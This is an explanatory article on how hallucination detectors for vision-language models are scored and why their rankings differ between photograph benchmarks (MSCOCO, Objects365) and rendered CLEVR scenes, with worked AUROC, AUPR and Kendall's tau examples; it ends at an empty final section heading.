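# Why rankings of visual hallucination detectors differ between photographs and synthetic scenes, and how to report the variance

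## Hallucination detectors and how they are scored

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. For example, it can caption a photograph or answer a question about one. VLMs sometimes produce statements that the image contradicts or does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores each answer or word, and the score should be higher when the answer or word is hallucinated. Anyone who runs a VLM can then flag the answers or words with high scores.

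Researchers rank detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with known contents. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated item as more suspicious than a random correct one. The ranking often changes when rendered scenes replace photographs, and understanding why requires knowing what each detector measures and what AUROC does and does not measure.

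*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) reserves "large vision-language model" (LVLM) for systems that handle images and text, and "multimodal large language model" (MLLM) for a wider class that includes audio and video. The detector papers use both terms for the same image-and-text models.

### From image to text

Most current VLMs have three parts, described in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya et al., 2024). A vision encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors, roughly one per small patch. A connector converts these into embeddings, vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image embeddings, followed by the prompt, and generates the answer. The number of image embeddings differs a lot between models. *Devils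 in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5, the open model that most detector papers start from, uses 576, while MiniGPT-4 uses 32.

Inside the language model, image patches and word pieces form a single sequence of tokens. Each token passes through a stack of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5) and has a vector, its hidden state, at every layer. Attention mixes information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives a token weights over itself and the tokens before it, which add up to one. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The model picks one entry, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so each token in a caption depends on the image, the prompt and the caption so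 far.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs lying to the left of a red sofa. A caption hallucinates an object if it mentions a cat. It gets an attribute wrong if it calls the sofa blue, a count wrong if it mentions three dogs, and a spatial relation wrong if it places the dogs to the right of the sofa. Most of the detectors below originally detected only invented objects. In the running example in *GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025), a model describing a birthday party adds a dining table that is not there.

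### Where the labels come from

To score a detector one needs to know which statements really are false. Four benchmarks supply most of the labels in this literature.

MSCOCO is a collection of everyday photographs that people have annotated for 80 object categories. The model describes each image in detail, and the description is scored with CHAIR, a matching procedure that Rohrbach and colleagues published in 2018. CHAIR picks out the object words, compares them and their synonyms with the annotators' list for that image, and counts every word without a match as a hallucination.

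**Objects365** uses the same task and matching on a more varied set of photographs. It has 365 categories and more annotations per image.

POPE replaces the caption with a yes-or-no question about a photograph, such as "Is there a dog in this image?" The correct answers come from object annotations. POPE chooses which objects to ask about at random, by how common they are, or adversarially (by how often they appear alongside the objects in the photograph).

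**CLEVR** contains computer-rendered scenes of simple solids, with questions about properties such as colour, material and relative position. Each scene has a scene graph, a machine-readable list of its objects, attributes and spatial relations, so a program can compute the right answer. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these graphs to write questions about attributes, existence, counts and relations, and kept the 462 whose answers they had verified.

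In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give examples of why CHAIR labels deserve some suspicion. If a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, CHAIR marks "people" as a hallucination. It counted the colour orange as the fruit so often that they dropped the word from their analysis. It also misses an invented second person next to a real one, because "person" is already on the list of objects in the image. Doing well on CHAIR labels therefore shows that a detector can find object words missing from that list, but not that it can detect errors in counts, colours or positions.

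### Detectors that read the output probabilities

Chen and colleagues call a detector "black box" if it needs only the model's output probabilities, and "white box" if it reads hidden states or attention weights. White-box detectors do not work on closed models, whose makers do not release these internals, so Wang and colleagues had to leave the white-box rows empty in their results for Gemini. Nearly all the evidence on white-box detectors therefore comes from open models, mostly with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues caution that frontier models may hallucinate at different rates.

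In the formulas below, $x$ is the image plus the prompt, $y_t$ is the token being tested, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. When a word has several tokens, detectors usually score only the first.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the simplest of them:

$$\text{NLL} = -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) gives a token a score of 0.11 if the model assigned it a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 if the probability was 0.2. Using NLL to detect hallucinations assumes that the model is unsure when it invents something. Park and Li object that VLMs tend to favour fluent text over accurate text. After "the cake sits on the", the word "table" is likely whether or not the picture has a table in it, so a hallucinated table would get a low score and go undetected.

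Token entropy takes in the whole distribution, and not just the token that the model chose:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the chosen word has a probability of 0.5, its NLL is 0.69 however the other half is distributed. The entropy is also 0.69 if one other word has all of that half, but it rises to 2.65 if fifty words share it equally. Token entropy therefore flags a likely hallucination where many continuations compete. Splitting probability between synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" also raises the entropy, even though the model has identified the object correctly.

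Semantic entropy deals with synonyms by working on meanings. One samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

In the simplest version, $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If five samples are "red", "red", "it is red", "blue" and "purple", the groups have shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the entropy is 0.95. Counting the four different strings separately would give 1.33. The method assumes that made-up answers vary from sample to sample. If a model answers "blue" all five times about a red cube, the entropy is zero, and the wrong answer gets the least suspicious score possible. The method also needs several generations per question and scores whole answers, while the other detectors here score single words in one pass. Chen and colleagues left it out of their comparison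 because of the extra passes.

### Detectors that read the image patches

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ belongs after the last layer, but nothing stops one from applying it earlier. This trick, the logit lens, gives a rough reading of which words a hidden state points towards. Internal Confidence, from Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, applies it to the image patches. With $h_l(k_i)$ for the hidden state of patch $i$ at layer $l$, the score of an object word $o$ is

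$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\ \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, h_l(k_i)\big)_o$$

and $1 - c_o$ measures suspicion. The assumption is that an object which is not in the picture gets a low probability in every patch at every layer. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues checked this on 5,000 MSCOCO images and found that $c_o$ was indeed higher for objects that were present than for absent ones. But a maximum is a fragile thing. With 576 patches and 32 layers there are more than 18,000 readings per word, and a single stray one is enough to clear a hallucination. The score also ignores the caption around the word, which Park and Li count as a weakness.

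SVAR, the Summed Visual Attention Ratio of Jiang, Chen and colleagues, measures how much attention flows from the word to the image. For each attention head one adds up the weights that fall on the image tokens, then averages over the $H$ heads and sums over layers 5 to 18:

$$\text{SVAR} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{l=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(l,h)}(y_t, i)$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}(y_t, i)$ is the weight from the word to image token $i$, and a low sum suggests that the word may be hallucinated. The method assumes that visual information reaches the word in these middle layers, and that hallucinated words receive less of it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this on captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B generated for 2,000 MSCOCO images. The captions contained 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object tokens. They found the expected gap between the two groups and an AUROC of up to 74%, almost nine points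 above Internal Confidence.

That assumption is now in dispute. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong visual attention in the middle-to-late layers, and that the difference lies in what the attended patches contain. The logit lens decodes those patches to the right word only when the object is real. This doesn't necessarily contradict the original finding, since SVAR stops at layer 18, but it makes the amount of attention look like a poor proxy for visual evidence. Park and Li add that attention tends to concentrate on certain tokens regardless of their content.

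Contextual Lens goes back to comparing vectors. Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, replaced the vocabulary probability with the hidden state that the word has in its sentence. In Chen and colleagues' formulation,

$$s_{\text{CL}} = 1 - \max_{l,\,i}\ \cos\big(h_l(k_i),\, h_l(y_t)\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. A hallucinated word, on this view, resembles no patch. The vector of "left" in "left of the sofa" carries some of its sentence with it, which the bare vocabulary entry does not, and the published version of 2025 reports improvements on spatial relations and attribute comparison.

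GLSim combines two similarities. For the local one, the logit lens picks the $K$ patches most likely to predict the word ($K = 32$ for LLaVA-1.5), and one averages the cosines between those patches and the word's own hidden state. The global one is the cosine between the word and the last token of the prompt, which comes after the whole image and serves as a summary of the scene. The score is

$$s_{\text{GLSim}} = w\, s_{\text{global}} + (1-w)\, s_{\text{local}}$$

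with $w$ around 0.6, and a low value is suspicious. Park and Li motivate the sum with two failures. The invented dining table fits a birthday party, so the global similarity lets it through, but no patch backs it up. In another picture a model reports a handbag where there is only the leather seat of a motorcycle. The seat looks enough like a bag to fool the local similarity, and there it is the global one that objects. GLSim therefore expects a hallucination to fail at least one of the two tests badly enough to drag the average down, and an object that suits the scene and resembles something in it should still get past. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) raises a further problem for any whole-image measure, namely that weak matches scattered over many patches can add up to a deceptively high total.

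### Adding the prompt: Instruction Lens Score

*Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) bases its detector, InsLen, on the tokens of a generic instruction such as "Please describe the image in detail." These tokens come after the image, so they receive visual information through attention, and the logit lens decodes some of them to objects in the picture. They also seem less noisy than the image patches. In one example, the patches point to a bag that does not exist, while the instruction tokens give it little probability. When Lai and colleagues computed a confidence score in the style of Internal Confidence from instruction tokens instead of patches, AUROC on MSCOCO rose by at least eight points on every model they tried.

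The score itself takes four steps. Write $z_j$ for the hidden state of instruction token $j$, and $h_o$ for that of the object word.

1. Find the highest probability that any instruction token gives the word: $S_{\text{cafe}} = \max_j \text{softmax}(W_U z_j/\tau)_o$. The temperature $\tau = 10$ flattens the distribution, to curb overconfident readings.
2. Multiply it by GLSim's local similarity: $S_{\text{cls}} = S_{\text{cafe}} \cdot s_{\text{local}}$.
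3. Average the four instruction tokens that point most strongly to the word into one vector $\bar z$, and measure how close the word lies to it: $S_{\text{con}} = 2 - \lVert h_o - \bar z\rVert / \lVert h_o\rVert$. Multiply this by $\bar p$, the mean probability that those four tokens give the word, to get $S_{\text{ccs}}$.
4. Combine the two: $S_{\text{InsLen}} = 0.4\, S_{\text{cls}} + 0.6\, S_{\text{ccs}}$. A low value is suspicious.

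Each term is a product that includes a probability read from the instruction tokens. If none of those tokens supports the word, the whole score is very low, however strongly the patches support it. InsLen is therefore based on the assumption that a hallucination may well leave traces in the patches but hardly any in the instruction. Lai and colleagues' ablation is consistent with this reading. On LLaVA-1.5, $S_{\text{cafe}}$ alone reaches an AUROC of 80.41%, against 86.93% for the full score. They also acknowledge a limitation: the instruction tokens sometimes encode a synonym of the word in the caption, which makes the word look less supported than it is.

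### AUROC and AUPR by hand

Raw scores from different detectors are not comparable. For example, to decide whether LLaVA-1.5-7B had hallucinated, Lai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0000094 for InsLen and 0.093 for GLSim. Comparisons therefore use measures that depend only on how each detector ranks the items.

An example caption names four correct objects (dog, sofa, lamp, rug) and three hallucinated ones (clock, cat, table). Two hypothetical detectors sort them as follows.

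| Place | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most suspicious) | clock (hallucinated) | lamp |
| 2 | lamp | clock (hallucinated) |
| 3 | rug | cat (hallucinated) |
| 4 | cat (hallucinated) | rug |
| 5 | table (hallucinated) | table (hallucinated) |
| 6 | sofa | sofa |
| 7 (least suspicious) | dog | dog |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the share of pairs of one hallucinated and one correct item in which the detector ranks the hallucinated item higher. A tie counts as half a pair, and a detector that guesses gets 50%. Here there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. Detector A ranks the clock above all four correct items, the cat above two and the table above two, which makes 8 pairs out of 12, or 66.7%. For detector B the counts are 3, 3 and 2, which also gives 66.7%.

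AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it depends on which class counts as positive. Precision is the share of positives among the items flagged so far, and recall is the share of all positives found so far. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each positive in the ranked list. With hallucinations as the positive class, detector A has positives at ranks 1, 4 and 5, where the precision is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/5, so its AUPR is 70.0%. Detector B has them at ranks 2, 3 and 5, and its AUPR is 58.9%. B scores lower because its top-ranked item is a false alarm. AUROC gives every misordered pair the same weight, wherever it occurs in the list.

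If we instead treat the correct objects as the positive class and read the list from the bottom, detector A scores 81.7% and detector B scores 83.0%. Detector B now ranks above detector A, even though the order of the items is unchanged.

The chance level moves as well. If a detector sorts at random, any stretch from the top of the list contains, on average, the same share of positives as the whole set. Precision then hovers around that share at every level of recall, and so the area under the curve equals it: 3/7 or 43% for the hallucinations above, 4/7 or 57% for the correct objects. (The hand calculation runs higher on tiny sets, because each positive counts itself; over random orders of these seven items it averages 58% for the hallucinations. With thousands of items the difference vanishes.)

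Park and Li count real objects as positives, as do Jiang, Chen and colleagues, whereas Chen and colleagues count hallucinations as positives. For SVAR on MSCOCO captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, Lai and colleagues report an AUPR of 91.33%, and Chen and colleagues report 51.9%. Most of that gap comes from the choice of positive class. Lai and colleagues adopt Park and Li's metrics and report that 22% of the object tokens are hallucinated, so chance AUPR is near 78% if real objects are the positives, as the size of their values suggests. For Chen and colleagues, chance is 25.1%, and it ranges from 15.1% to 26.2% across their six models. In an extreme case from Lai and colleagues' CLEVR results, Internal Confidence has an AUPR of 99.40% on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 but an AUROC of only 51.79%. The detector barely separates correct from incorrect outputs there, and its AUPR is high because the model makes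 very few mistakes.

### Why AUROC has no common scale

AUROC does not depend on the share of hallucinations, and 50% means chance on every test set. But the score still depends on which errors the set contains, so an 80% on one benchmark is not necessarily better than a 70% on another. For example, the clock in detector A's list is an easy hallucination to catch. Without it, the remaining hallucinations, the cat and the table, each outrank two of the four correct items, and the AUROC falls from 66.7% to 50% even though the detector has not changed.

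For a mixture of error types the arithmetic is exact. If a share $\pi_t$ of the hallucinations is of type $t$, and all types face the same correct items, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_t \pi_t\, \text{AUROC}_t$$

A detector that scores 90% on invented objects and 60% on wrong colours scores 84% overall on a set where four in five errors are invented objects, but 66% on a set where four in five are wrong colours.

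Lai and colleagues report what looks like an example of this. They tested GLSim on two versions of LLaVA with different additional training. Its AUROC was 83.68% on LLaVA-RLHF and 72.36% on LLaVA-RLAIF-V, which hallucinates only 6.72% of its object tokens. They attribute the drop to the extra training, which they say removed many of the easy errors and left the hard ones. The training also changed the hidden states that GLSim reads, however, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. GLSim's AUPR rose from 94.79% on LLaVA-RLHF to 96.89% on LLaVA-RLAIF-V. InsLen's AUROC fell less than GLSim's, from 86.37% to 80.14%, so its lead grew from under three points to almost eight.

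## The same detectors on photographs and on rendered scenes

AUROC has no common scale across benchmarks, so a detector that scores 73% on MSCOCO and 51% on CLEVR may not have dropped in rank, because the other detectors' scores may have fallen too. The order of the detectors can still be compared across benchmarks. Lai and colleagues, who presented InsLen at ICML in 2026, ran it and six older detectors on MSCOCO, Objects365 and CLEVR. For some VLMs, the order on MSCOCO is almost useless for predicting the order on CLEVR, while for others the two orders are largely the same.

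### How Lai and colleagues set up the comparison

The experiments used five open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl3, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. Each model described photographs from MSCOCO and Objects365 in detail, in at most 512 tokens, and CHAIR matching labeled the object words as real or hallucinated. Each run used 5,000 randomly drawn images, and the published scores are means over three runs with different random seeds. The models decoded greedily, always picking the most probable token, so a model writes the same caption for the same image every time. A new seed presumably changes only which images are drawn.

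Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built *CLEVR* to test visual reasoning without letting models exploit the regularities of the real world. Their software draws a random scene graph with three to ten objects and renders it. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Every question is also a small program. For example, "How many red things are there?" filters the scene graph by colour and counts what is left. Johnson and colleagues also discarded questions selectively until the answers within each family of similar questions were roughly evenly distributed, so a model gains little by always giving the most common answer. Because the objects are random, the presence of one doesn't help a model guess whether another is present, whereas in a photograph of a birthday party a model can reasonably guess that there is a dining table.

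In each run, Lai and colleagues asked each model 5,000 CLEVR questions, though they describe the sample as 5,000 images in the main text and 5,000 questions in the appendix. The questions covered attributes, comparisons of attributes, existence, counts and comparisons of numbers. The detectors had to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, whereas on MSCOCO they had to distinguish invented objects from real ones.

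Moving from MSCOCO to CLEVR thus changes the images, the task and the kind of error all at once. The results can show that the order changes, but they can't show which of these differences is responsible. (POPE helps with that, since it keeps the photographs and changes the task.)

Seven detectors have results on every benchmark: NLL, token entropy, Internal Confidence, SVAR, Contextual Lens, GLSim and InsLen. An eighth, EAZY, blanks out suspicious image tokens and checks whether an object disappears from the new caption. It has no CLEVR result, so the comparisons below leave it out.

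### The scores

The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent, first on MSCOCO and then on CLEVR.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl3 | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 65.19 → 50.58 | 78.41 → 49.39 | 66.14 → 64.34 | 64.33 → 63.90 | 64.12 → 58.25 |
| Entropy | 63.29 → 51.92 | 67.78 → 60.93 | 57.32 → 63.01 | 65.56 → 64.00 | 66.23 → 72.67 |
| Internal Confidence | 73.45 → 41.72 | 81.62 → 47.18 | 65.07 → 53.76 | 71.89 → 51.79 | 67.68 → 56.11 |
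| SVAR | 73.97 → 50.82 | 77.59 → 62.09 | 70.36 → 70.71 | 73.08 → 51.23 | 75.36 → 73.01 |
| Contextual Lens | 70.83 → 49.32 | 73.91 → 47.68 | 57.55 → 65.62 | 61.02 → 52.39 | 63.35 → 56.89 |
| GLSim | 83.24 → 50.31 | 82.38 → 48.61 | 67.12 → 68.47 | 68.03 → 70.26 | 73.32 → 62.71 |
| InsLen | 86.93 → 62.34 | 85.50 → 61.32 | 75.11 → 74.01 | 82.41 → 75.52 | 81.02 → 77.72 |

The standard deviations (SDs) over the three runs range from 1.2 to 2.8 points on MSCOCO and from 0.7 to 3.7 points on CLEVR. With this much variation, a one-point gap between detectors with neighbouring ranks is weak evidence that one is better, but comparing a gap with an SD is not enough to decide whether it is real.

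The change in ranking is most striking for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. SVAR falls from second on MSCOCO (73.08%) to last on CLEVR (51.23%), while GLSim rises from fourth (68.03%) to second (70.26%). GLSim climbs because SVAR and Internal Confidence each lose more than 20 points and drop below the other five detectors. Its own score rises by only two points, which is weak evidence that it is suited to rendered scenes. Entropy and NLL also climb two places each, even though their scores fall slightly. Without SVAR and Internal Confidence, the remaining detectors rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

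On Qwen3-VL, entropy rises from fifth to third place, and its score also rises, from 66.23% to 72.67%. GLSim loses more than ten points and falls behind entropy. Internal Confidence drops from fourth place to last. SVAR and InsLen keep the top two places.

On LLaVA-1.5, GLSim falls from 83.24%, a clear second place, to 50.31%, which is chance. Most of the other detectors end up there too.

These changes matter to someone who picks the best of the six older detectors on MSCOCO and then uses it on CLEVR. With mPLUG-Owl3 and Qwen3-VL, they would pick SVAR, which is also the best older detector on CLEVR. With LLaVA-1.5, they would pick GLSim, which scores 1.6 points below the best older detector on CLEVR. They would also pick GLSim with InstructBLIP, where it scores 13.5 points below the best, and SVAR with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, where it scores 19.0 points below.

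### Kendall's tau

Describing columns one by one makes it hard to say how much an order has changed overall. Kendall's tau puts a number on the agreement between two orders. One takes every possible pair of detectors and checks whether the same member of the pair is ahead on both benchmarks. If $C$ pairs agree, $D$ pairs disagree and there are $n$ detectors without ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

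Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Seven detectors form 21 pairs. On LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 12 pairs rank in the same order on MSCOCO and CLEVR and 9 rank in the opposite order, so tau is (12 − 9)/21 = 0.14. All nine pairs that change order include SVAR or Internal Confidence.

The next table gives tau for all five models, calculated from Lai and colleagues' mean AUROCs. The last two columns leave out InsLen for a reason explained below.

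| Model | MSCOCO and Objects365 | MSCOCO and CLEVR | MSCOCO and Objects365, without InsLen | MSCOCO and CLEVR, without InsLen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.73 | −0.33 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.62 | −0.05 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.73 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The detector rankings on the two photograph benchmarks agree fairly well for every model, even though Objects365 has more than four times as many object categories as MSCOCO and almost all its scores are lower. (For NLL on InstructBLIP and Objects365, the main table gives 61.56% and the appendix gives 69.56%, but tau is 0.62 with either value.) The MSCOCO and CLEVR rankings agree about as well for mPLUG-Owl3, somewhat less for Qwen3-VL, and hardly at all for the other three models. Comparing Objects365 with CLEVR gives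 similar results, with taus of 0.05, −0.05, 0.43, 0.14 and 0.81 in the order of the table. For Qwen3-VL, the Objects365 ranking is as close to the CLEVR ranking as it is to the MSCOCO ranking.

Results from an independent group also suggest that the order of the detectors is fairly stable when they score objects in descriptions of photographs. *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors, six of them the older ones in the table above, on MSCOCO and on Pascal VOC, another collection of photographs. For the four models it ran on both sets, tau is between 0.71 and 0.86 (again calculated from the paper's means).

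But a group's results on two photograph sets share the same code, prompts and settings, which also affect the rankings. For NLL with InstructBLIP on MSCOCO, Lai and colleagues report 78.41% and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 65.30%. The two groups' rankings of the six older detectors have a tau of only 0.33 for this model, compared with 0.73 for LLaVA-1.5. Some of the disagreement between any two published rankings therefore comes from something other than the images.

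Tau is also a coarse measure with only seven detectors. Swapping two neighbours changes it by about 0.10, so the difference between 0.62 for Qwen3-VL and 0.71 for mPLUG-Owl3 amounts to one such swap. Two unrelated orders of seven detectors have an expected tau of zero, with an SD of 0.32. The values of 0.05, −0.05 and 0.14 are therefore consistent with the MSCOCO and CLEVR orders being unrelated, but also with a moderate relation.

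A bigger problem is that tau counts every swap equally, so two detectors that trade places by a tenth of a point count as much as two that trade places by twenty points. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 have similar taus, even though their detector results changed in very different ways between photographs and rendered scenes.

### Reversal, narrowing, collapse and stability

A new benchmark can affect the ranking of detectors in four distinct ways, and a single model can show more than one.

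A rank reversal occurs when detector A beats detector B on one benchmark and B beats A on another, both times by more than noise explains. GLSim and entropy are a good candidate on InstructBLIP, where GLSim leads by 14.6 points on MSCOCO and entropy leads by 12.3 points on CLEVR. Anyone choosing between them needs to know whether they will be working with photographs or rendered scenes.

The gap between two detectors can also narrow without reversing. On Qwen3-VL, SVAR leads entropy by 9.1 points on MSCOCO but by only 0.3 points on CLEVR. The order is the same, so this pair still raises tau, even though SVAR's advantage has almost disappeared. The choice of detector matters less when the gap narrows, but after a reversal the detector that did better on photographs is the wrong choice for rendered scenes.

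Collapse means that the detectors fall to about 50% together, so their order carries little information. This is mostly what happened on LLaVA-1.5. On MSCOCO, the six older detectors range from 63.29% to 83.24%. On CLEVR, five of them lie between 49.32% and 51.92%. Ten pairs of detectors on this model swap order between the two benchmarks, and seven of those pairs are within this narrow band. The other three involve Internal Confidence, which fell further, to 41.72%. Below 50%, a detector tends to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones, so inverting its score would work better. Only InsLen stays clearly above chance on CLEVR.

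The likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5 can hardly do the task. *TruthLens* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it answers 43.43% of CLEVR questions correctly. Johnson and colleagues tested two simple baselines that never saw the image. These were right about 50% of the time on questions about size or material, 33% on shape, 12.5% on colour, and close to 50% on whether two objects share an attribute. A model might therefore reach roughly 43% on a mixture of questions by guessing. If a model is guessing, its hidden states and probabilities need not differ between right and wrong answers. Wu and colleagues give a related explanation, that models with weak attribute reasoning form representations in which right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart.

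Even then, a detector could score somewhat above 50% without detecting anything about individual answers. A guess at "yes" or "no" is right far more often than a guess at one of eight colours, so a detector that happened to rate colour answers as more suspicious would beat chance. Whether this accounts for part of InsLen's 62.34% is unknown.

With InstructBLIP, only some of the detectors collapse on CLEVR. Four score between 47.18% and 49.39%, and the order among them is as uninformative as it is on LLaVA-1.5. Entropy, InsLen and SVAR stay at 61% to 62%. The order of GLSim and entropy therefore reverses because GLSim fails completely, while entropy, which came last on MSCOCO, keeps most of its modest ability.

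The ranking of detectors changes least between photographs and rendered scenes for mPLUG-Owl3. InsLen, SVAR and GLSim take the first three places on both MSCOCO and CLEVR, and none of their scores changes by more than 1.4 points. Below them, Contextual Lens gains eight points and Internal Confidence loses eleven. The CLEVR ranking differs from the MSCOCO ranking on three of 21 detector pairs, and so does the Objects365 ranking. For this model, moving to rendered scenes changes the order no more than moving to a different set of photographs.

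### Does the best detector stay the best?

InsLen comes first on MSCOCO and Objects365 with all five models, and first on CLEVR with four. With the fifth, InstructBLIP, it is second to SVAR on CLEVR by 0.8 points, well within the noise. The top detector in the MSCOCO results of Lai and colleagues is therefore a good choice for CLEVR too. This is the strongest point against a blanket claim that rankings from photographs don't transfer.

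It also inflates tau, because a detector that comes first on both benchmarks adds six agreeing pairs however the others rank. The study set out to promote InsLen, and InsLen's designers ran the comparison. Without InsLen, tau between MSCOCO and CLEVR turns negative on three of the five models, as the table above shows. Values of −0.20 or −0.33 show that InsLen supplied most of the agreement on those models, but with only six detectors they aren't evidence that the orders are opposed.

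The size of InsLen's lead varies. On CLEVR, it beats the next detector by 10.4 points on LLaVA-1.5, where all the other detectors' scores collapse, and by 3.3 to 5.3 points on the three newest models. For Qwen3-VL on MSCOCO, Lai and colleagues report a lead of 7.70 points over GLSim, which they call the strongest baseline. But SVAR scores higher than GLSim there, so InsLen's lead over the strongest older detector is 5.66 points.

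The appendix reports separate scores for the two halves of InsLen, the patch-based $S_{\text{cls}}$ and the instruction-based $S_{\text{ccs}}$, and their order reverses between datasets. On InstructBLIP, the patch-based half leads on MSCOCO, by 83.09% to 76.18%, but trails on CLEVR, by 53.76% to 60.73%. On LLaVA-1.5, it leads by less than two points on MSCOCO and trails by eight on CLEVR. InsLen adds the two halves, so the stronger one can compensate for the weaker one on each dataset. That would explain why InsLen stays in first place even though the ranking of its two halves changes.

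### A second set of results from the same group

The paper by Wu and colleagues shares five authors with the one by Lai and colleagues. Their detector, TruthLens, fine-tunes the VLM so that the probability of a rarely used token indicates whether an object is real. It ranks first on both MSCOCO and CLEVR with every model they tested. However, they fine-tuned it separately for CLEVR on 6,500 training samples, so this result doesn't test whether a detector transfers from photographs to rendered scenes. More usefully, they also ran the six older detectors on five VLMs, with 5,000 test items and three seeds. Two of these VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, are the same as before.

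For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the two papers report these mean AUROCs:

| Detector | MSCOCO, Lai and colleagues | MSCOCO, Wu and colleagues | CLEVR, Lai and colleagues | CLEVR, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 64.33 | 64.33 | 63.90 | 89.39 |
| Entropy | 65.56 | 65.56 | 64.00 | 90.29 |
| Internal Confidence | 71.89 | 71.89 | 51.79 | 35.98 |
| SVAR | 73.08 | 75.46 | 51.23 | 75.75 |
| Contextual Lens | 61.02 | 61.02 | 52.39 | 71.45 |
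| GLSim | 68.03 | 76.94 | 70.26 | 82.60 |

Four of the six MSCOCO scores match the earlier paper's to the hundredth, so Wu and colleagues probably reused them. The scores for SVAR and GLSim are new, and they undo that paper's most striking reversal, since GLSim is now ahead of SVAR on both benchmarks. GLSim's SD on MSCOCO is 2.14 in both papers, although its mean differs by almost nine points. SVAR's SD is also unchanged. New runs would be unlikely to produce the same SDs, so these SDs are hard to rely on.

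The CLEVR scores differ far more, by 12 to 26 points. Entropy and NLL are the top two detectors in the newer results, whereas GLSim was the best of the six in the older ones. Tau between the two CLEVR rankings is 0.47, even though nearly the same people ran both experiments on the same model and benchmark. That is lower than the tau of 0.73 between the MSCOCO and Objects365 rankings for this model and the same six detectors.

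Detector rankings on CLEVR are probably unstable, partly because LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 makes so few mistakes there. Lai and colleagues report AUPRs of about 99.5% for the three detectors near chance, which implies an error rate of about half a per cent, or roughly 30 wrong answers among 5,000. A detector's rank therefore depended on how it scored about 30 answers per run. Wu and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.98% for the same model, which means about 100 wrong answers. That is apparently more than three times as many errors, so the prompt, the questions or the marking presumably differed too.

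For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the newer paper also reports a higher GLSim score on CLEVR, 59.89% instead of 50.31%, and GLSim, Contextual Lens and SVAR keep their first three places from MSCOCO. Over the six older detectors, tau between MSCOCO and CLEVR is 0.60, compared with −0.33 in the earlier paper. It is also higher than the tau of 0.47 between MSCOCO and Objects365. Such a large change between papers is consistent with reading the LLaVA-1.5 results as a collapse, because when most detectors are near chance, small differences in the set-up can produce almost any order.

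Wu and colleagues found large changes in the rankings on the stronger models. Tau between MSCOCO and CLEVR is 0.07 on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and −0.33 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.73 and 0.60 between the two photograph sets. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, NLL ranks last on MSCOCO (63.76%) and first on CLEVR (88.72%). The model answers 97.70% of the CLEVR questions correctly, so neither a collapse nor guessing can explain the change in rank.

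In both papers, the ranking of Internal Confidence and entropy usually reverses between MSCOCO and CLEVR. Lai and colleagues find that Internal Confidence beats entropy on MSCOCO with all five models, by 1.5 to 13.8 points, and loses to it on CLEVR with all five, by 9.3 to 16.6 points. On Objects365, Internal Confidence leads with every model except Qwen3-VL, where it trails by a point. Wu and colleagues find the same reversal between MSCOCO and CLEVR with four of their five models, although the CLEVR gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B is only 1.6 points in their appendix (6.7 in their main table). With the fifth model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, entropy leads on both datasets, by 2.2 points on MSCOCO and 55.8 on CLEVR.

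## Whether the images, the questions or the errors change the order

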